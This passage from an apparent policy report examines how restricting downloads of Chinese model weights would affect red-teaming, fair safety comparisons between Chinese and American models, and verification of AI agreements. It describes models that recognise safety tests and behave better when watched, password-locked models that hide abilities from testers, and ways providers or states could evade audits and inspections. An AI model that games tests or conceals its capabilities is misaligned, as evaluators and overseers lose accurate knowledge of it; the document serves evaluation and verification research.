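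Bot Mutiny supports the claim about undetected differences with research on insecure code written in response to politically sensitive prompts. This evidence is relevant because a standard coding benchmark never mentions topics such as Tibet and so would miss the effect. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that the laboratory Neo Research found that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can recognise when they are being tested. This also supports the claim, since such models may behave better in a test than in use.

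But the same evidence makes it less likely that the problem is specific to Chinese models. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, writes that Chinese models only recently went from almost no test awareness to nearly the level of American models. Chinese models also differ from one another. When Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, put hundreds of politically sensitive questions to models from several countries, some Chinese models criticised their government freely, and GLM-5.3 Flash answered "Yes" when asked whether China violates human rights.

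Finding 5 is therefore right about ordinary evaluations, but the published evidence for it doesn't show a deliberately planted trigger in any Chinese model. The evidence also suggests testing the models as an alternative to avoiding them, since CrowdStrike could measure an effect with ordinary prompts and a few servers once it suspected one. Smalley (2026) notes in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the committees themselves recommend that the government evaluate Chinese models systematically. The committees also want to bar the models from federal systems and contract work, with only a narrow waiver process. Unless the waiver covers testing, the ban would hinder those evaluations.

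### Testing through the developer's API

If the weights of new Chinese models could not be downloaded outside China, foreign red-teamers would have to work through the developers' APIs. The most obvious obstacle is the terms of service, which commonly forbid users to bypass safeguards, although trying to do so is most of a red-teamer's work. The company can close a group's account six months into a study, and the group has little recourse against a company in another country.

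Chinese law is another concern for red-teamers. Rules in force since 2023 require providers of public AI services in China to act against anyone who uses them to break the law, keep records and report the matter to the authorities. It is unclear how far these rules apply to a foreign academic using an international version of a service, so researchers who request malware as part of their tests may want to find out before they start.

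The developer also sees every prompt. CAISI keeps its sets of malicious requests and hijacking attacks private so that developers can't train on them, and these sets would each lose much of their value once sent to the company under test. A developer could block the exact prompts that worked without fixing the underlying weakness, and the next round of tests would then show an improvement even though other attacks would still work as well as before. The questions can also be sensitive, because a government institute that asks a foreign company's model about pathogens reveals which dangers it is considering.

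Testers can currently keep their prompts from the developer by renting an open-weight model from a hosting company in a third country. This works only while the developer publishes the weights or licenses them to such a host.

Filters also make test results harder to interpret, as they did in the study of censorship through DeepSeek's API. If a harmful request fails, the tester may not know whether the model refused or a filter blocked the exchange. The difference doesn't matter to API customers, but it does if the weights later leak or the developer publishes them, because the weights don't include the filters.

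### Safe harbour and flaw disclosure

American researchers faced account bans well before export controls became a factor. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre and colleagues (2024) asked AI companies for two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue researchers who test its models in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not suspend their accounts for the same work. Because malicious users can also claim to be researchers, Longpre and colleagues suggested having an independent body, such as a university, vet applicants, or giving researchers a transparent way to appeal suspensions.

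A year later, Longpre and colleagues' *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) proposed a standard form for reporting flaws, company disclosure programmes that accept more than conventional security bugs, and a shared centre that passes reports on to everyone affected. The centre would be useful because jailbreaks often work on several companies' models, while most reporting channels lead to only one company.

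Companies have only partly adopted the 2024 proposal. After seeing a draft, OpenAI extended its existing protection for security researchers to academic research on model safety. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have paid outsiders for jailbreaks, but they usually choose who can take part, and OpenAI's programme on biological risks required a confidentiality agreement. A researcher who is barred from publishing is less independent than one who can download a model without signing a contract.

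DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu don't seem to have made comparable promises. They also share limited information about their own testing. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found that only 31 of 857 releases by nine Chinese companies since 2021 had a published safety result for the specific model, and only nine had one by launch day. The companies may have tested more in private, and many of the releases were probably minor versions that few people would expect a company to test separately. Zhipu did announce in August 2026 that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

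Until now Chinese developers have had little reason to offer a safe harbour, because testers worried about being banned could download the model instead. If the developers stopped releasing weights, a safe harbour would become the main protection for foreign testers, and the developers would have to build one almost from scratch. A safe harbour still wouldn't give testers access to gradients or a way to remove refusals.

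Chinese law could also restrict reporting to a shared disclosure centre. Since 2021, China has forbidden anyone to share details of an undisclosed flaw in a network product with foreign organisations other than the product's maker. It is unclear whether a jailbreak counts as such a flaw. If it does, a researcher in Shanghai could report one to OpenAI but not to a foreign centre that would warn everyone else.

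### Controls on vulnerability-discovery tools

Testers need attack tools as well as models. China's October draft would restrict AI technology for finding software vulnerabilities and ban the export of AI technology for generating malicious code. This would probably affect foreign laboratories little at first, because most of their shared tools come from outside China. For example, CAISI ran its agent tests of GLM-5.2 with Inspect, free software from the UK AI Security Institute. It tested the model's ability to build exploits with ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University based on 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome.

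Sharing such tools makes results from different testers comparable, though small differences in setup still matter. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent on ExploitBench in CAISI's own assessment and 24 percent in the joint assessment of Kimi K3. If Chinese researchers could neither contribute to common tools nor send their own abroad without a licence, each side would increasingly test with software that the other couldn't inspect. The automatic licence for open releases might help with tools that only find flaws, but a tool that also writes and varies attack code might fall under the ban.

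The case for control has some evidence behind it, however. The House report cites public accounts of break-ins at several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in the autumn of 2026 by an attacker using an open-source penetration-testing tool from China, powered by a DeepSeek model. Penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses, but the software works just as well without permission. Defenders in Seoul would want a copy of that tool to learn what it can do, and a ban on new exports would make its successors harder for both defenders and attackers to get.

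## Comparing the safety of models across countries

Shared testing software doesn't guarantee a fair comparison between models. To find out whether Chinese models are less safe than American ones, researchers have to measure both in the same way. This is harder because outsiders can download the best Chinese models but not the best American ones.

### What a fair comparison needs

A gap between two models' scores should come from the models, not from how the test was run. The table lists five conditions for this. The system prompt, in the second row, is a set of standing instructions a model receives before the user's text.

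| Condition | With downloaded weights | What can go wrong through an API |
|---|---|---|
| Same model version throughout | The tester keeps one file and checks its hash | The provider changes the model between runs |
| Known settings and system prompt | The tester chooses both | The provider adds instructions or filters without saying so |
| Equal effort to draw out abilities | The tester can try any prompt, tool or training method | Filters, usage limits and account rules cap the effort |
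| Tests in several languages | The same bare model answers in each language | Filters may work better in one language than in another |
| Repetition by others | Anyone with the hardware can run the same file | The version has gone, or the provider refuses the second tester an account |

Small differences in setup can change a model's scores. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, it used a short prompt from Zhipu that only tells the model how to format its answer. Without that prompt, the scores were 5 to 10 percent lower. CAISI also had to choose a numerical precision, and it used the 8-bit version because Zhipu seems to serve that version to its own customers. It then reproduced Zhipu's published results on two benchmarks to check that it had set the model up correctly. An API user could repeat this last check but would have to accept the provider's choice of precision.

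Access to weights lets testers put equal effort into each model, but they still have to do the work. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that it made no special attempt to get the best performance out of the open models it tested in July 2026, and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result. Access to weights also doesn't make it cheaper to translate a test into Swahili.

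Open weights help researchers study models that recognise when they are being tested. Chow cites DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose reasoning included a remark that the scenario was probably fictional. Anyone who runs an open model can read all of its reasoning, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's APIs mostly return summaries. Counting such remarks would therefore tend to overstate how aware Chinese models are of tests compared with American ones.

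### A gap of six points

Suppose a tester sends 200 harmful requests to an American model and 200 to a Chinese one, both through APIs. The American model refuses 90 percent and the Chinese model 84 percent. The standard error, which measures how much chance alone would typically move the difference, is

SE = √(0.90 × 0.10 / 200 + 0.84 × 0.16 / 200) ≈ 0.0335

or about 3.35 percentage points. The 95 percent confidence interval for the gap runs from roughly −0.6 to 12.6 points. It includes zero, so the gap isn't statistically significant. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of this size, the tester would need about 490 requests per model. If both models receive the same requests, a comparison request by request can often manage with fewer.

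Sending more test requests doesn't correct for a hidden system prompt. Suppose the American provider instructs its model to decline anything doubtful, and this raises the refusal rate from 82 to 90 percent. The tester would then rank the American model as refusing more than the Chinese one, when without the instruction it would refuse less. The eight-point increase is hypothetical, but Zhipu's harmless formatting prompt changed maths scores by about as much.

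A tester with both sets of weights could give the two models the same instructions, but a tester with only the Chinese weights would have to compare a bare model with a finished product, the same mismatch as in CAISI's safeguard tests.

### Is the API running the model it names?

The first condition in the table is harder to check than it looks, because a provider can replace a model without changing its name. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, devised a statistical test for this. It works on an endpoint, meaning one company's online version of one model, and needs nothing from the company except answers:

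1. Pick a few dozen prompts. Gao and colleagues mostly used 25 snippets of Wikipedia text, which the model had to continue.
2. Run the published weights on a private machine and collect about ten answers to each prompt.
3. Collect as many answers from the endpoint, with the same settings.
4. Take pairs of answers to the same prompt and count the positions at which both have the same character.
5. Average these counts for pairs from the weights (A), pairs from the endpoint (B) and mixed pairs (C).
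6. Calculate the distance D below, and compare it with the distances that arise by chance between two batches of answers from the weights.

D = A + B − 2C

If the endpoint runs the published model, mixed pairs are about as similar as the others and D is close to zero. If D is larger than nearly all the chance distances, the endpoint is probably running something else.

In simulations, the test detected a typical alteration, such as lower precision or a hidden watermark, about 77 percent of the time. It also detected fine-tuning on computer code from how the model continued Wikipedia text, so training on one subject evidently affects a model's output on others.

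Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. They flagged an endpoint only if it differed from Meta's weights at both full and half precision, and 11 of the 31 did. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model. Only two of the nine providers had disclosed changes that could affect the answers. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Gao and colleagues disclose that Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the providers that passed every test, and say the company didn't learn of the research before publication.

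An endpoint that fails this test isn't necessarily less safe. Gao and colleagues didn't measure refusals, and on a coding benchmark the distance between two endpoints was only moderately related to the difference in their accuracy. But some public benchmarks test open models through commercial hosts, so a host's shortcut can affect the developer's published score.

Later studies have included Chinese models. *API-TAIL* (2026) used 26 endpoints that ran either Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B or Google's Gemma 4 31B. It addresses a weakness of simpler tests for model substitution, which can be misled when an honest host's default system prompt or sampling settings change the answers. Those settings shift the whole batch of answers together, whereas a substitute model produces individual answers that are unusual for the claimed model at any temperature, the setting that controls randomness. The method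 uses this difference and wrongly flagged honest endpoints at most 6.9 percent of the time. When a provider sent one request in ten to a cheaper model, the method detected it at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. The study used the 26 endpoints as examples of honest hosting, so it doesn't estimate how often hosts of Chinese models substitute other models.

Reduced precision is harder to spot. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) tried to tell a 4-bit copy of a very small Qwen3 model from the 16-bit original by its text alone, and found that success depended on the prompts and on the model. If a provider diverts a share ε of requests to the worse copy, and a diverted answer gives itself away with probability q, the number of requests needed is about

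m = ln(1/δ) / (εq)

where δ is the accepted risk of missing the fraud. For a 5 percent risk, with a tenth of requests diverted and half of the diverted answers recognisable, 60 requests are enough. If only one diverted answer in twenty is recognisable, the auditor needs 600. A determined provider can also cheat the auditor. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) cites work showing that providers can escape detection by substituting at random or by treating benchmark questions differently from ordinary ones.

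If the developer withholds the weights, step 2 of Gao and colleagues' test becomes impossible. A tester can still compare answers from the developer's API today with answers from the same API in six months. That would reveal an unannounced change to the model, but not whether the API was running the advertised model at the start. Inspectors under an international agreement would have the same problem.

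### How far behind are the Chinese models?

CAISI's 2026 comparisons mostly measure capability. They are relevant to safety because a more capable model can do more damage if misused, and because the lag between closed and open models gives defenders time to prepare.

CAISI gives different models overlapping sets of tests and combines the results with a method from school examinations called item response theory. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty d, and the chance that the model solves the task is

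P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − d))

CAISI finds the values of θ and d that best fit all the results, then converts the abilities to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times DeepSeek V4 Pro's.

CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5, released eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of only two months. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, DeepSeek scored 90 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 96. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another language, DeepSeek scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. CAISI's figure is probably the better guide, as with other private tests,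 especially as CAISI says it chose its tests before seeing any results, but nobody outside CAISI can run PortBench to confirm it.

The table shows these results alongside UK AISI's. The lag is the time between the releases of the Chinese model and the American model it most resembled.

| Chinese model | Tester | What the tests covered | Closest American model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Overall capability | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
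| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | Short cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Overall capability | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Cyber capability | Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Short cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Attacks on simulated networks | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

The two institutes agree closely on GLM-5.2's cyber skills, although they used largely different tests. UK AISI measured lags of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap in cyber skills seems to have narrowed.

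The American center, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is supposed to evaluate "adversary" systems and help secure American dominance of international standards. This more openly national mission makes independent confirmation more important. For open models, laboratories in other countries can still provide that confirmation, at least on the public tests.

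### When the strongest models are missing

In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI briefly compared Kimi K3 with other models without its weights, running a few tests before the download was available. K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, eight points more than GLM-5.2. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. Because there was so little data, the estimate of K3's overall cyber ability had a wider margin of error than the estimates for the other models. UK AISI left K3 out of its own comparison until the weights were available.

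If the institutes had tested only models that were downloadable at the time, GLM-5.2 would have represented China. It was 17.5 steps behind the American leaders in the network attack, compared with 11.5 for K3. A government relying on GLM-5.2's result would have thought it had more time than it did.

A country looks weaker in a capability comparison when its best models are missing. The effect on a safety comparison is less predictable. A country's largest models may refuse harmful requests more reliably than its small ones, so leaving them out would make its developers look less careful than they are. But companies may also withhold the models that do badly, which would make the country look safer. If four models refuse 95, 90, 80 and 55 percent of harmful requests, the average is 80 percent. Withdrawing the last one raises the average to 88 percent without making any model safer.

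Leading American companies already cause some of this bias by keeping their strongest systems to themselves for a time, which excludes those systems from public comparisons. The Chinese draft could add to it if Beijing stopped granting automatic licences, because the top models would then disappear from download-based comparisons.

### Joint tests by national institutes

Governments have tried to standardise such tests by running them jointly. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes did most of this work. It was founded in November 2024 and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. UK AISI (2026) lists ten members, not including China: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

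The network's first joint exercise, in November 2024, used Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The second, in February 2025, examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, reports that Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the second exercise. It used two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, including Mandarin, Cantonese and Telugu. Because the weights were open, every institute could in principle work on an identical model.

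Safeguards were weaker in some languages than in others, and the size of the gap depended on the type of harm. The language model that graded the answers was also less reliable in some languages, so human reviewers had to check its grades. This complicates comparisons between Chinese and American models. A test that uses only English could favour American models. Translating the test could remove that bias, but using an automatic grader could introduce new errors.

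The third exercise, published in July 2025, evaluated agents, covering leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, 2025). The institutes used both open and closed models and focused more on methods than on scores, which was sensible because an agent's result depends on its tools and budget as well as on the model. Because of this focus, the exercise did not rank models or countries.

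It is unclear whether the United States took part. UK AISI lists nine participants, not including the United States, while Japan AISI's *Evaluation reports for the 2nd and 3rd joint testing exercise* counts ten countries. China did not take part. The network has since turned to common rules for evaluation, which members discussed in San Diego in December 2025. CAISI, which hosted the meeting, said afterwards that it would keep advocating for American interests in these talks.

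### Chinese evaluators and American models

Chinese organisations also test both countries' models. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety group, runs a platform that tracks models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* explains that the platform covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control, and that it is the first in China to focus on catastrophic risks. Concordia wanted regular measurements because developers' own tests follow no common standard and one-off studies can't show a trend.

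Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published its own comparison of Chinese and American models in July 2025. The comparison examined seven kinds of risk, including cyberattacks, deception and self-replication. Some models reached the lab's "yellow lines", which serve as early warnings, but none crossed a "red line".

These projects overlap a good deal with what CAISI and UK AISI measure. A benchmark that Chinese authorities began building in 2026 may overlap less. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that it addresses concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations. If China ranks models by how often they invent facts and the United States ranks them by how well they resist misuse by hackers, each government could truthfully report that its own country's models are safer.

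Access is much worse for Chinese researchers who want to test American models. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in mainland China. OpenAI has blocked API traffic from there since July 2024, and in September 2025 Anthropic also barred companies elsewhere that are majority-owned by Chinese firms. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that both companies require organisations to register before using their models that are best at hacking. A Chinese institute would presumably have trouble qualifying. Concordia's platform shows that these barriers don't stop all testing. Chinese researchers can also download American open models, though these are weaker than the closed ones.

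Even with an ordinary account, a Chinese evaluator would have less access to American models than CAISI has. CAISI tested the capabilities of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models with the companies' outer filters switched off, so that refusals wouldn't hide what the models could do. A Chinese evaluator would have to test the filtered models and would probably underestimate their hacking ability.

Researchers without an official account sometimes use shadow APIs, unofficial services that resell access to models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied Gao and colleagues' test to three of them. At one reseller, the models sold as GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini gave answers to mathematics and science questions that differed measurably from those of OpenAI's models. A safety study that used this reseller could wrongly attribute another model's failures to OpenAI. Because GPT-5's weights are secret, *Real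 Money, Fake Models* had to use answers from OpenAI's official service as the reference. Researchers whom OpenAI has shut out can't collect those answers.

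## Checking compliance with future agreements

If governments ever agree to limit AI, the inspectors who verify compliance will have the same trouble getting access to models as researchers who compare them, and their mistakes will matter more. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is restrained too. Open weights seem to offer some of that confidence, since they let one country examine another's models without asking. How much they would help depends on what the agreement limits.

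### What an agreement might limit

| What the agreement limits | What inspectors would check | How much the weights help |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | How many chips there are, where they are and what they compute | Little |
| Dangerous capabilities | Test scores after removal of the model's refusals | A great deal |
| Public release | Whether the weights are online and whether the model exceeds the limit | Only for testing the model |
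| Deployment without safeguards | The running service, including its filters | Partly |

Inspectors can learn little from a finished model about how much computing went into it. They can work out the number of active parameters from the files, but not the number of training tokens. A model with the dimensions of Qwen3.8-Max would have files of the same size whether Alibaba had trained it on 36 trillion tokens or 175 trillion. A developer that secretly broke the limit also wouldn't publish the model.

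Inspectors would look at the chips. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Together they could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in 29 days. If inspectors could account for only nine tenths of the chips' work, the remaining tenth would be enough to complete a hidden run of that size in about 290 days.

A ban on releasing weights is easier to police than a limit on training because publication happens in the open. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the American and Soviet positions on a complete ban on nuclear tests differed over the number of on-site inspections, with Moscow willing to accept three a year and Washington wanting seven. The treaty they signed that August banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside, but left out underground tests. Publishing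 weights is similarly visible to outsiders, whereas training a model in a data centre is harder to detect, like an underground test.

Inspectors could only partly check compliance with deployment rules from a model's weights, because the weights don't include a commercial service's filters and standing instructions. To check those, they would have to query the service or examine the computers that run it.

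### What a hash can prove

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short number, called a hash, that serves as the file's fingerprint. The commonly used SHA-256 function produces a hash of 256 binary digits. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single digit of the file gives a completely different one. There are 2^256, or about 10^77, possible hashes, and nobody has found a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash as a given file.

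A hash can therefore tie a test report to a particular file. A developer could give inspectors the hash of a secret model today without revealing anything useful about the weights. If it showed them the file a year later, they could hash it, compare the two hashes, and know that nobody had altered the file since. Hashing the 1.56 terabytes of Kimi K3 would take about 26 minutes at one gigabyte a second.

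But a match only shows that two files are identical. Two different files can also contain what is for all practical purposes the same model. If W₁ and W₂ are the weights of two successive layers, and P is a table that only changes the order of the numbers between them, then

W₂ f(W₁x) = (W₂Pᵀ) f(PW₁x)

The reordered model gives the same answers, apart from tiny rounding differences, but has a different hash. An agreement that banned a list of hashes would be easy to evade by slightly changing one weight.

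A hash also cannot show which model a data centre is running. The operator could keep the declared file on a disk for inspectors to hash while the chips ran a different model. Inspectors therefore need to check that the chips are running the declared model, and there are at least three ways to do this.

One method is remote attestation, in which the chip calculates a hash of what it loads and signs the result with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. Inspectors then have to trust the chip and its maker, which is awkward when the maker is American and the inspector Chinese, or the reverse. The operator also has physical access to the chip and can attack it. In 2025, academics used an attack called TEE.fail to extract such keys from recent Intel and AMD server processors with equipment costing under 1,000 dollars.

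Inspectors could also record some of the data centre's inputs and outputs, then repeat the computation with the declared weights on a machine that both sides trust. The results don't always match exactly, even when the operator is honest, because chips round after each addition and may add the same numbers in a different order. Inspectors would have to allow for small differences, and a dishonest operator could try to hide cheating within that allowance.

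A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical proof that a model with a given fingerprint produced a particular output from a particular input, and it doesn't reveal the weights to anybody. In 2024, Sun, Li and Zhang's *zkLLM* produced one for a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes. That is fast enough for spot checks but not for every answer from a commercial service, and Kimi K3 has more than 200 times as many parameters. The statistical tests that compare an online service with published weights take much less computation, but they require the weights as a reference.

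### Do download restrictions weaken verification?

The argument that they do has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Parties to an AI agreement must be able to assess each other's models.
2. A reliable assessment needs white-box access.
3. Download restrictions take that access away.
4. Download restrictions therefore weaken verification.

The parties would need to assess models to enforce a limit on dangerous capabilities, but they could enforce a limit on training compute by counting and monitoring chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concentrates on compute limits because researchers don't yet understand AI safety well enough to write an ideal rule, which might allow a model only after an international body had approved the evidence for its safety. However, compute is only a rough measure of how dangerous a model is. By the estimate given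 earlier, training Qwen3.8-Max took about a fifth of 10^26 operations, so a limit set at the threshold in the Chinese draft would not have covered one of the largest open models in the world.

The claim that assessment needs white-box access is strong where an agreement caps capability, because a state that wants to keep a forbidden model has a motive to make it look weak. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password. A tester with only API access and no password would have seen a weak model. Fine-tuning the models on a few good solutions often recovered the hidden ability in full, and sometimes recovered other abilities locked with different passwords. Fine-tuning is therefore a much better test than querying the model, though it might not expose a capability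 that a state had done its best to hide. Queries might be enough if the agreement only required a public service to refuse certain requests.

A treaty can give inspectors access that the public lacks, so the weakest premise is that restricting downloads would deny them access. New START, the nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia that ran from 2011 to 2026, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year at bases closed to outside researchers. An AI treaty could let inspectors examine weights in a guarded room or through a remote service that runs white-box experiments. It would have to override some export rules, such as the Chinese draft's licence requirement for private copies.

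Many of the models that matter most are closed, including the strongest American ones. The US government can now examine China's best open models without offering comparable access in return. If China withheld its weights, American negotiators would have to offer something for access to them. With no precedent in AI to go by, it is unclear whether that would make mutual inspections more likely or just leave both governments knowing less.

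An agreement may even require a restriction on downloads. If two governments promised to keep models with certain abilities off the internet, being unable to download such a model would be a sign of compliance.

The remaining argument concerns the years before a treaty. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, draws on nuclear verification to urge experts to prepare the technical work now, even if a political opening seems unlikely. He also proposes an exchange between verification experts. The history of nuclear verification gives this advice some support. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting the size of underground nuclear tests in 1974, but it did not enter into force until 1990, partly because the United States doubted that it could check Soviet compliance. In 1988, Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada and American scientists measured a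 Soviet one in Kazakhstan, which helped settle the dispute over methods.

With open weights, researchers can practise in a similar way without waiting for a summit. A group in Shanghai and another in Boston can download the same Qwen model, confirm that the hashes match, run the same inspection procedure and see whether they reach the same verdict. They could do most of this with an American model too, but inspectors who had practised only on American models would know less about how Chinese models are built and normally behave, so they would find it harder to notice anything odd. Download restrictions thus seem more likely to hurt preparation for verification than verification itself under a treaty that grants proper access.

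### How inspectors could check training and use

Shavit set out the best-known scheme for monitoring training compute in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), named after a language model from Google DeepMind. It would work roughly as follows:

1. Governments track specialised AI chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody can secretly collect a large number of them.
2. At random moments, software built into each chip stores a fingerprint of the weights the chip is working on.
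3. The developer keeps a record of each training run, including the data, the settings and copies of the weights saved along the way.
4. Inspectors take a random sample of chips and read the stored fingerprints.
5. The developer produces the training record that explains each fingerprint, and inspectors repeat parts of the training to check that the record is genuine.

Sampling makes inspection feasible. Suppose a country has a million AI chips, and 10,000 of them have stored a fingerprint from an illegal run. Inspectors who examine 300 chips at random have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of them. The calculation fails if those 10,000 chips are in a building the inspectors don't know about, so the scheme has to begin at the factory.

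Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud tried step 5 on small language models in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). A model briefly predicts text better after training on it, so if a developer says it used certain passages between two saved copies, the later copy should predict those passages unusually well. Their checks caught every method of faking a training record then known from earlier research. The checks require the saved weights, but the developer would need to share those only with inspectors.

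Baker and colleagues' *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) covers the use of models as well as their training. It describes six largely independent layers of verification:

- One layer relies on security features built into the AI chips.
- Two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, so that inspectors needn't trust the chips themselves.
- Three rely on people, for instance on employees who report violations.

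There are six layers because each will sometimes fail. If each missed a violation half the time and their failures were unrelated, all six would miss it once in 64 cases. A government that set out to cheat would try to defeat several layers at once, so all six would fail together more often than that. Baker and colleagues therefore look for combinations in which one layer covers another's weaknesses. They give options for finding hidden flaws planted in large numbers of chips, keeping count of computation when a data centre does the same work twice, and protecting whistleblowers from their own governments.

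The scheme applies to work that uses thousands of advanced chips, so it would not catch someone cheaply removing the refusals from a downloaded model. An agreement that depended on models keeping their safeguards could not rely on monitoring data centres once the weights were public.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* divides the job into three tasks: finding the chips, showing that known chips aren't doing a large training run, and showing that the results of a model's safety tests are authentic. Only the last of these is about the model itself. For finding chips, one method uses the speed of light. If a chip answers a signal from a known computer after t seconds, it can be no farther away than

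d = ct / 2

where c is the speed of light. An answer within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres, which could rule out some countries but not locate a building. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built location software that relies partly on such delays.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) finds that governments could verify many kinds of agreement without speculative advances in technology, even if cheaters have strong technical abilities. Doing so would still take a lot of engineering and diplomacy. Baker and colleagues caution that nobody has yet built or thoroughly tested many of the technologies they describe.

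Bucknall and colleagues judge that work on verification methods and shared protocols may be suitable for cooperation between geopolitical rivals (*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, 2025). They reach this view despite the risk that joint research could advance dangerous capabilities, expose secrets or give a rival a chance to do harm. An open-weight model makes such work easier to arrange because neither side reveals a secret by using it.

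The most recent proposal, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026), has authors in China and the West and examines how governments could turn broad goals into specific claims that an inspector can check. For example, "our companies test their models responsibly" could become "the company ran this test on the file with this hash before release". The paper discusses three approaches that could complement each other, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and notes that the methods differ in maturity. It also calls for research that both countries can trust, further testing, and the involvement of public authorities and companies.

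Parts of these proposals exist as products or laboratory experiments, but no governments are known to have used a full scheme to check each other's AI development.

### A ban on releasing models with biological capabilities

Suppose the United States and China agree to ban the public release of models above a certain level of biological capability. They set the limit at solving 60 percent of 200 unpublished laboratory problems, after a tester has removed the model's refusals and fine-tuned it with a fixed amount of computing power. A Chinese company wants to publish a new model.

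The company first declares the model and gives American inspectors its hash. Whether China normally allows downloads makes no difference at this stage, because the weights aren't public yet. The treaty has to give the inspectors private access.

The inspectors' findings depend on the kind of access they get. Through an API, they might see the model solve 45 percent of the problems and conclude that it complies. With the weights, they might raise the score to 66 percent by fine-tuning. (Both percentages are invented.) Even then, with 200 problems, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 59 to 73 percent, so the true rate could still be just below the limit. To narrow the margin to plus or minus three points, the inspectors would need around 1,000 problems, or the agreement would need a rule for borderline cases. This is a fair example of the definitions and mechanics that Panda,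 in a heading, calls "really annoying (and critical)".

It is also hard to decide who should see the test questions. If the Chinese company sees them, it can train the next model to fail them. If American inspectors keep them secret, the Chinese government can't confirm that the test was fair. The two governments might each write half the questions and run the test on a machine that both have examined.

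Suppose the model scores well below the limit and the company publishes its weights. If foreigners can download them, anyone can hash the files and confirm in under an hour that the company released the model that the inspectors tested. Laboratories in any country can then repeat the capability test. If a group in Seoul finds a better method of fine-tuning next year and the score rises to 70 percent, both governments will hear about it. Open weights would therefore help the parties discover the mistake, but they couldn't undo it, because nobody can recall copies that have already been downloaded.

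If China keeps the weights and offers the model only through an API, the company has not released it as the agreement defines release. Foreign researchers could keep querying the model but couldn't repeat the fine-tuning. Any later discovery would depend on whether the treaty let the inspectors return. The company could still withdraw the model or strengthen its filters.

A model that failed the test would stay private, and the inspectors would watch for leaks. If a suspicious file appeared online, they could compare its hash with the declared one. A match would show where the file came from, but a mismatch wouldn't rule out a leak, because whoever leaked the file might have altered a single weight. The inspectors would need the original weights to compare the rest.

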